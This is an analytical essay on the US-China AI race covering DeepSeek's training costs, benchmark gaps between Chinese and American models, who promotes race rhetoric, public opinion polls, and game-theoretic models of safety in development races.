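This figure came from a technical report a month earlier on V3, the model that DeepSeek later turned into R1. The engineers had used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rent of two dollars per chip-hour, for a total of 5.576 million dollars. They said this left out earlier research and trial runs. It also left out salaries and the price of buying chips, on which the research firm SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had spent more than 500 million dollars. Later that year, DeepSeek disclosed that the additional training to produce R1 had cost 294,000 dollars.

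The six million dollars was therefore the cost of one successful training run. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts comparable American runs at tens of millions, so DeepSeek's was several times cheaper. Many people compared its figure with the billions American companies were spending on data centres, which made the difference look hundreds of times larger. People had similarly taken DeWitt's ratio to mean something it didn't, although both he and DeepSeek's engineers had published the caveats to their figures.

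Investors could have read the cost figure in December, but they reacted only on 27 January, after DeepSeek's app had become popular in the United States. Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its value that day, almost 600 billion dollars, the biggest one-day loss for any company in American stock market history. The Nasdaq index fell by 3.1 per cent. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* attributes the alarm, which soon faded, partly to DeepSeek giving away what American firms hoped to sell.

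Government policy is harder to connect to DeepSeek than newspapers suggested at the time. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the day R1 came out, so R1 can't have been the reason. His adviser David Sacks nevertheless said that R1 proved Trump was right to revoke it. OpenAI and its partners announced their $500 billion Stargate data centre project on 21 January, before the market fell. Several states did respond directly to DeepSeek by banning its app from government devices.

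Some people thought R1 showed that the export controls on chips had failed, while others concluded that the government should tighten them. In April 2025 the administration restricted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed this within months. In July it published an AI Action Plan that began by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai at the time. A Chinese participant at a meeting there told her that this sentence made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

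A smaller alarm followed in June 2026, when the Beijing company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that some experts called it a "mini DeepSeek moment". Sacks, by then out of government, concluded that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down." Financial markets hardly reacted this time. People who warned of a foreign lead in 1958 and 1983 had mostly asked for public money, but by 2026 those giving such warnings often asked for fewer rules, since private companies were already spending more than any government programme.

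### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers can test Chinese models within days of their release, whereas nobody in 1983 could test the Fifth Generation computer because it didn't exist. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies have built every leading model on this index since 2023. Through about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

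Results for 2026 vary with the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and found that the gap was widening, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, points out that an independent index showed a steady gap, and suspects the agency of a political agenda. GLM-5.2 matched the scores of a Western model released only four months earlier.

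Some of the disagreement arises because developers can see the questions on some tests in advance. Before GLM-5.2 came out, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on published tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suspects that Chinese laboratories train their models to do well on the published tests, perhaps without meaning to. This would also explain why DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro level with American models that were well ahead on CAISI's private tests.

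Results are also mixed in hacking, which worries governments most. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports. But in a joint British and American assessment that July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 for top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

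The most recent estimates are from the autumn of 2026. 80,000 Hours estimates a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a projection that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent foreign chips and to copy American models. Together, these figures suggest a lag of about half a year to eight months, with no trend clear enough to rely on.

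Many news reports give the gap as a percentage instead, which looks much more alarming. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the best American model led by 2.7 per cent. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) quoted Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 per cent for June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, claimed about 3 per cent in October. In November, however, Tom's Hardware listed scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one, a gap of 28 per cent.

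The percentage gap between Chinese and American models depends on the test. Exame reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 on command-line tasks, against 85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and 13 against 26 on long programming projects. A small percentage gap can also correspond to a delay of many months. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, 6 per cent below the leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0. American models had already passed 144.6 in April, more than seven months earlier.

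Even the lag in months depends on how it is defined, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose an American model scores 140 in January and another scores 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 146 in December. The Chinese model is five months behind the first American model that beat it, and 11 months behind the last one it beats. If American progress followed a straight line between January and July, the lag is a little over seven months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, recommends fitting smooth lines like this, so that the result at least doesn't depend on the timing of a single release.

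### Why does the belief that China is catching up persist?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argues that Americans keep saying China is catching up even though measurements keep showing it behind. Her essay replies to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in September 2026 called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable systems so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wrote that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead they would need to feel safe, nobody had a clear answer, and she says that in practice the answer is always "the larger, the better".

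She thinks people fill the gap between the measurements and their fears with other Chinese advantages, and answers these one at a time:

- **Talent.** Some well-known researchers have returned to China. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States. Industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
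- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and apps such as WeChat keep outside crawlers away. Companies in both countries therefore train on much the same, mostly Western, internet.

Qian says that people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities and single examples for the general picture. The reaction to China's 2017 plan is a clear example of the first mistake. She concludes that "but China" is more a psychological problem than a question of capability, and that without a stated threshold, people can always use "get ahead first" as an argument against slowing down.

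The best reply is to accept her measurements and point out, as 80,000 Hours does, that six months is not long. Early in 2026, Anthropic built Claude Mythos, the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and people expect China to match it within months. A country that stays six months behind will still get every dangerous capability six months later. If American companies paused for a year and Chinese companies didn't, the lead could disappear. Samm Sacks, who is critical of race talk, also calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A person can hold this view without irrational anxiety.

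The reply assumes, however, that Chinese progress would continue at the same speed without American help. Based on computing power alone, researchers would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind. Much of the difference between that figure and the actual lag comes from distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips. If American laboratories stopped releasing better models, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the American lead might shrink by less than a month for each month that passed. 80,000 Hours itself uses these facts to argue that the United States has more room to slow down than it thinks.

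Qian is right that better measurements have not settled the matter, and anyone who wants a bigger lead first should answer her question about a threshold. She is less convincing when she treats the remaining disagreement as mostly psychological. Whether seven months is enough depends on how long the safety work takes and how fast Chinese companies could advance on their own, and nobody has measured either.

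### What recurs, and what famous alarms leave out

In every case, someone wanted a policy change before the foreign event. Hill and Elliott wanted aid for education, Robert Kahn of DARPA wanted a larger computing budget, and Trump had already decided to revoke the executive order. So it is easy to exaggerate how much the alarms changed. The clearest example of a change that an alarm did cause is the creation of ARPA.

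Each fear also had some real basis, and grew when people repeated it without the original qualifications. The size of the error varied widely. The Soviet lead in rockets was real, the missile gap was actually in America's favour, and Chinese models are close behind American ones. Nobody could have told from the experts' alarm alone how accurate a fear was. Correcting a mistake didn't reliably reverse the policy, as the Minuteman programme shows.

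These five alarms are a biased sample, because historians and journalists mainly remember foreign programmes that frightened people and were followed by heavy spending. They therefore exaggerate how often ambitious announcements cause alarm and how often alarm produces money. Dozens of governments have published national AI strategies since 2017, and almost none worried Washington. In March 2016, days after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, South Korea announced a trillion won (about 860 million dollars) for AI over five years. France promised 1.5 billion euros in 2018. Both are American allies with much smaller economies than China's, so the lack of alarm is not surprising.

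Japan provides a better comparison. In 1992 MITI followed the Fifth Generation with the Real World Computing programme, a ten-year project on neural networks and parallel and optical computing with a similar budget. Its technology turned out to be closer to the future of AI than the Fifth Generation's. Yet Americans were far less afraid than in 1983, and their government joined Japan in a project on optical components. By then Japan's stock and property markets had collapsed, American chipmakers were recovering, and the Fifth Generation had disappointed its admirers. Any of these changes could explain the calmer reaction, but the content of the plan can't, which suggests that alarm depends heavily on what people already believe about the country announcing it.

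The sample may also be biased towards mistakes. People tend to remember a correct warning about a rival as foresight rather than as an alarm, so historians who study false alarms will overestimate how often alarms are false.

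## Who promotes race language and whether the public shares the fear

Americans hardly worried about MITI's 1992 programme, so a foreign plan alone doesn't frighten people. Since 2018 researchers have tried to find out who presents Chinese AI as a threat, mostly by looking for race language in news articles, hearings and official strategies.

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. They thought the two together could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cited their paper but presented the possible danger as a fact, claiming that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely.

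### Counting race language

In 2020, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made an early count of race language for *Mainframes*. They searched more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI development as a race between two or more actors. They classified each description by purpose: to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change, or to criticise the race idea itself. Most were explanations. The Americans who most often used race language to motivate a change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

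A year later, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They counted 1,702 uses of race language, more than twice the count for killer robots, mass unemployment or an economic gold rush. But more than 95 per cent of the AI articles used none of these four themes, and even in 2020 only 1.3 per cent used race language.

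Both CSET studies included competition between companies. In the larger one, a computer searched for words such as "battle" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so an article about Google competing with Microsoft could count as much as one about the United States and China. Google appeared in these articles more often than any other organisation. *RheFrameDetect* (2021), which describes a program that finds such language automatically, counted a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook and IBM in speech-processing competitions.

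PR Newswire, a service that companies pay to distribute their press releases, accounted for 380 of the 1,702 uses of race language, more than any other outlet. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounted for about 30 per cent. Companies therefore wrote much of this language themselves, although most of them were probably promoting products rather than warning about China.

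In both studies, race language peaked as a share of AI coverage in 2015, two years before China published its national plan, so the plan can't have started the talk of an AI race. The counts don't show when fear of China began, because they combine national and commercial rivalry.

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, collected 300,000 words from politicians, officials, companies, advocates, academics and members of the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. The dominant metaphors were a race, a journey, a war and a building project. Stone, who was writing to help advocates of safer AI, concluded that industry speakers chose their metaphors deliberately and those advocates did not.

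*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. It groups passages from the hearings by theme, one of which is "AI nationalism". Industry witnesses first connected lightly regulated AI with American values, and several senators then took up the connection. This is some evidence that the idea passed from firms to legislators, but not very strong evidence, because senators choose their witnesses and may have heard the argument before the hearings.

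One witness, Rijul Gupta of the company DeepMedia AI, warned senators against adopting regulations like China's. His warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that American rules would give China the lead, because China evidently had rules of its own.

Newspaper readers may encounter less race language than senators do. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares AI news around the world and finds that North American coverage emphasises caution more than innovation or collaboration.

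### Is the race an American invention?

ÓhÉigeartaigh went much further in 2025 than he had in 2018. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the argument in more detail: a race needs two competitors who are trying to win, but Chinese leaders talk about AI in different terms, and the companies racing to build AGI are mostly American and competing with each other.

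The claim is plausible for superintelligence, but not for AI in general. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that in October 2018 Xi Jinping ordered China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, write that China, the United States and the European Union all often see AI as part of an arms race. They think this distorts what is happening and prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race". The longer study behind their article, PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), found that economic and security aims are mixed with a desire for status, and that governments rarely use their chances to cooperate.

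### What companies ask for

Before publishing its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the Trump administration invited comments. Transformer reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and in support of every proposal. These proposals included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Other companies and investors have also used China to support their requests:

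| Who | Request | How they used China |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Senate testimony, 2018 | No restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition | American firms would fall behind Chinese ones |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, House testimony | More military spending on AI | China was spending three times as much as the United States |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | Rejection of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
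| American Edge Project, funded by Meta, 2025 | No patchwork of state AI laws | Such laws would let China surge ahead |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Tighter export controls on chips | China could overtake America economically and militarily |
| Nvidia | Looser export controls on chips | America wins by selling its technology to the world |

Almost all these requests would benefit the person or company making them. Scale AI won a defence contract worth 249 million dollars in 2022, Nvidia wants to sell more chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need those chips. Amodei and Nvidia cite the same rivalry to ask for opposite policies. Both may be sincere, because people can agree that there is a race and disagree about how to win it. A government that believes in the race therefore still has to decide what to do about chips.

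These examples are not a fair sample, because Transformer was arguing that Silicon Valley had persuaded Washington to adopt the idea of an AI race. The article's author and ÓhÉigeartaigh are not independent critics, since they wrote the research behind the article together. Transformer's main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND, two think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's strategy towards China. A count of every submission to the Action Plan, including those that never mention China, would be better evidence.

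*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likens this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison is only partly right, because AI companies know more than legislators about their own unreleased models but have no obvious advantage over intelligence agencies in knowing what Chinese laboratories are doing.

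An episode from 2017 comes closest to threat inflation. Transformer, citing The New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". The official may well have been right, but the account is second-hand and doesn't show what Altman believed.

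Some of the fear was clearly sincere. Axios reporters said that senior Biden officials were "unusually blunt in private" that every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead. In public, the officials had talked more about ethics, misinformation and jobs. If they had only wanted to use China as a public argument, they would have emphasized it more in public than in private. But they were talking to reporters and may have wanted to sound tough.

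The motives of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, are harder to judge. In 2024 he wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake in the race to AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar programme to build data centres and power supplies. He then founded an investment fund, now reportedly worth more than 1.5 billion dollars, that buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies. Someone who believed his argument would invest this way, but he also stands to make money if others believe it.

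### The case that the rivalry is real

The case for race language can be sound even if the people making it have a stake in the race. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that AI will profoundly change what makes a country militarily strong. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, agree, and say that this is why the United States and China are investing so much. Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, adds that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. If they are right, a country that slows down alone could lose its independence to an authoritarian rival, and leaders who avoid alarming language are hiding the danger from voters.

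The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the leader's advantage would be decisive. A commentator for the Lowy Institute accepts that AI is important but expects Chinese laboratories to reach superintelligence soon after American ones, much as other countries followed America in building the atomic bomb. To be decisive, the advantage would have to become overwhelming before China caught up, and nobody knows whether it would. These doubts weaken the case for racing but don't refute it, because a government doesn't need to be certain of a disaster to prepare for it.

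People can also accept the rivalry but reject the language of a race. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA writes that China believes it must surpass the United States and that neither government is willing to compromise. But he calls "AI arms race" a stale metaphor, because AI is not a weapon and there is no agreed way to measure who is ahead. The historian Niall Ferguson keeps the metaphor in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026) but uses it to argue for arms control.

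### Can race language fulfil itself?

Many critics worry that talk of a race could create one. In their account, American leaders declare a race, Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants permanent dominance and speed up their own programme, and Americans then cite the faster Chinese programme as proof that they were right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also argues that China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

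Verity Harding leads the Cambridge project behind the essay collection of June 2026. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she says that leaders who think they are in a life-or-death race will have only one rule, "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up", because nobody knows where the finish line is. In the same collection, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy, the war historian Lawrence Freedman shows how domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as any real need. The economist Diane Coyle thinks the race metaphor also harms countries such as Britain, because it makes wanting some AI of their own look like choosing a side.

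The race framing can also limit what politicians feel able to propose at home. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in Washington to call for international cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Such attacks make supporting cooperation politically riskier, though Sanders made his proposal anyway.

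The Cambridge collection adds little evidence that this happens. Its contributors are experienced, but the project invited them to question the metaphor, so their agreement isn't surprising. Chinese documents attributing a decision to what Americans had said would be much better evidence. Even those would be hard to interpret, because Beijing has also had to respond to American actions. Export controls, for example, gave it a good reason to build its own chips, whatever American officials said.

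Race language may make agreements harder to reach, but it evidently doesn't rule them out. Harding recommends the space race as a model because diplomacy turned it into a rivalry with rules. American politicians openly called it a race, and Washington still agreed on those rules with Moscow. Within days of the attacks on Sanders, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI.

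### What Americans tell pollsters

Many more Americans think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 36 per cent said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 per cent said the United States was. Another 18 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 33 per cent were not sure. American models lead on most tests, and even most of the alarmed experts don't claim that China is ahead. Dahlkamp's *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) reports from a global poll that people in other countries also believe China leads.

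This belief has not caused general panic. When Pew asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 43 per cent said extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important. Among people aged 65 or over, 56 per cent said extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

Other pollsters have asked whether people would accept slower AI progress for the sake of safety, and many of them had an interest in the answer. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a survey that Gallup ran in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which is associated with Eric Schmidt and promotes American competitiveness against China. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. America's New Majority Project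 publishes polls with advice on how to use them in political arguments. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on work by the polling firm Change Research. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey by RAND, a think tank, which also published it.

| Survey | Sample | What people had to judge | Result |
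|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | Importance of the US being world leader, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more, 37% gave 10 |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | US adults | Safety and data security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or the fastest development with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for the rules |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China | Majority for stricter rules |
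| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| America's New Majority Project, undated | Americans | Whether Chinese Communist leadership in AI is a greater risk than rapid American development | More agreed than disagreed |

RAND concluded that Americans see AI as a contest the country must win, but respondents could rate leadership a 10 without giving up anything for it, just as most people would call good roads important. The Gallup question mentioned slower development as a tradeoff, but it didn't mention China. Its result is more persuasive because one of the sponsors had no obvious reason to want that result.

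Change Research asked the most relevant question, because it named China and presented losing the lead as a possible result of stricter rules. A majority still chose the rules, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In an earlier Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, in March 2025, majorities also wanted to keep America's lead and to slow China's progress. Voters evidently want both safety and the lead, but most put safety first when the two conflict.

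America's New Majority Project got a more hawkish answer by asking people to compare two dangers instead of two policies. It told readers that the threat of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions, but admitted that only a minority wanted rapid development. The AI Policy Institute made its opposing option unattractive by having it place all responsibility for AI on users. Across eight wordings, 59 to 78 per cent of respondents supported oversight. In another of the institute's questions, 57 per cent would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one without special rules, but only 38 per cent would ban it if the alternative came with safeguards.

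None of these questions explained what Americans would lose if China led. Someone who imagines a slightly better Chinese chatbot will probably accept the risk of a Chinese lead more easily than someone who imagines a Chinese military advantage. The majorities for safety are large enough to show that most voters don't want rules abandoned, but we can't tell from them how voters would react to a real Chinese lead.

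### What race messages change

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a message, because researchers decide at random who reads it. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and described their experiment on race messages in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

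- a call to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, quoting a National Security Council official
- a warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, quoting Elon Musk
- a similar warning, with Stephen Hawking's appeal to use AI for the good of all people

They then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should "invest more in AI military capabilities" to avoid falling behind China, even at the risk of a worse arms race. The second was that it should "work hard to cooperate with China", even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

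On average, people weakly agreed with both. Only the Musk article made a clear difference, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. The call to stay ahead of China changed very little.

The experiment could not measure the full effect of race language because everyone, including those who saw no article, had already read about an arms race. The result means only that one more nationalist message made little difference after that introduction. The Hawking article contained much the same warning as the Musk article but had no clear effect. The difference could be due to the person quoted, the appeal to humanity or chance, so the Musk result would need to be repeated before anyone could reasonably base a campaign on it.

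Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger experiment in seven countries in December 2025, with 14,239 respondents. They asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary AI regulations with different features, to estimate how much each feature mattered. Overall, people chose regulations aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Americans clearly preferred safety. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

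People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. The 2,036 Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and the 2,012 Americans had no clear preference. This may be because rivalry makes people less willing to share control over AI, or because people in large countries trust their own country more. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the proposals didn't mention a rival.

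### Where the alarm starts

The specific claim that safety rules will make America lose the race seems to come from firms and officials, who use it in hearings and filings, rather than from the public. Most voters reject its conclusion. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, good educations and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others. These groups resemble AI policymakers more than the average voter does.

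RAND found that people who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important, but were not noticeably more worried about Chinese leadership. It concluded that this worry comes from people's general view of China. Firms and officials therefore only had to connect an existing fear of China to AI. They may also influence public opinion. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans thought American leadership extremely or very important, against 34 per cent of Democrats, which could mean that Republicans were following their president. None of the surveys cited here followed the same people before and after a speech or an advertising campaign, so they can't show how much of people's opinion came from politicians.

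Race language may affect policy even if the public is not alarmed. Feigenbaum wanted to reach the people who would have to fund AI, and companies now make their case to those who would regulate it. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 per cent said too much.

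## Mathematical models of races and safety

AI developers watch each other when deciding how carefully to test their systems. Economists and philosophers study such decisions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They can use it to work out, for example, when a close race would make every developer less careful.

### A race between two teams

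Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that many later authors start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. In the simplest case there are two, a leader and a follower, and each knows how good the other is. The model uses four quantities:

- **Capability** (c) is how good a team is at building AI, before it makes any choice about safety.
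- **Safety level** (s) runs from 0, no precautions, to 1, full precautions. It is also the probability that the winner's AI works without causing a disaster.
- **Capability gap** (Δ) is the leader's capability minus the follower's.
- **Enmity** (e) is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is c − s, and the team with the higher score builds its AI first. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, while a disaster is worth 0 to both. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

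The three authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. A leader that is sure to win wants to be as careful as possible, because its expected payoff is simply s. But if it is too careful, the follower will overtake it:

1. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The follower can win only by going below s − Δ, because it has to make up the whole gap by skipping precautions.
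2. If the follower does this, its AI works with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
3. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. The follower therefore accepts defeat as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ. This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's safety level is then Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without the intermediate steps. Lower safety levels can also be stable if the follower takes so few precautions that the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. But the follower would then rather lose the race than win it, so Δ/e is the more sensible prediction.

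With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the probability of disaster is 20 per cent. To win, the follower would have to set its safety level just below 0.4, for an expected payoff of about 0.4. Its expected payoff from losing is also 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it has no reason to try to win.

Suppose that both teams wrongly believe the gap is only 0.1. This example is an illustration, not a result from the paper, which assumes that teams that know the gap know it correctly. The leader now chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the probability of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The leader gains nothing from this, because with a true gap of 0.4, the follower couldn't have beaten a leader at 0.2 even by taking no precautions.

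Threat inflation could cause this harm even if the leader was never in danger of losing. Race language could also raise enmity by making people mind defeat more. If the teams know the true gap of 0.4 but enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

### Is it better not to know?

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

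| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, a race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Such teams choose their precautions for an average race, whereas a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions sharply. The level of enmity determines whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's. When enmity and µ are both 0.5, two teams have a 78 per cent chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability, and a 67 per cent chance if each knows both.

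More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce it when each knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak than the most capable of two.

The result about information depends on an extreme assumption, so it may not be a reason for governments to keep their AI progress secret. In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), showed that this assumption matters by adding luck, so that a small lead only makes winning somewhat more likely.

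Teams that learn they are close in capability may cut precautions, but teams that learn they are far apart compete less. When luck matters enough, the second effect is stronger, so it becomes safer for every team's capability to be public. The danger is then usually greatest when each team knows only its own capability.

They also questioned the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system can be dangerous too, the total risk rises. Losers tend to be weak teams that skip precautions, and each team is tempted to rely on the other's care. Their historical example is the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. In their account, the Americans put development before safety partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got.

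### When carelessness spreads

Teams in these models work out the best choice in advance, but real developers may copy whoever seems to be doing well. The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues modelled this kind of imitation in 2020. In their race, developers who skip precautions move faster by a fixed factor but may suffer a disaster that wipes out all their gains. Successful strategies spread through the population as developers copy them.

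In a short race with a very large prize, where careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, careful development is better for the group if carelessness leads to disaster more than about 33 per cent of the time. But careful development spreads on its own only if the risk is above about 78 per cent. Between these figures, carelessness spreads although everyone would be better off without it, so safety rules would help. Below 33 per cent, the group gains more from speed than it loses in disasters, and strict rules would do harm. This last conclusion depends on disasters hurting only the developer who caused them, whereas people fear that a disaster from the most advanced AI would hurt others too.

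Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied a race in which waiting gives competitors time to learn, and asked when making a technology safer leads them to take more risk. According to Emery and colleagues, a larger gap between leader and follower reduces the danger in this race when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. This contradicts the simple model, where a larger gap never makes the leader less careful. One possible reason is that a follower who fears losing may gamble on a hastily built system. In the simple model the follower has no chance to do so because the leader always wins.

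### Companies and the price of speed

The 2026 models mostly describe companies instead of countries. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

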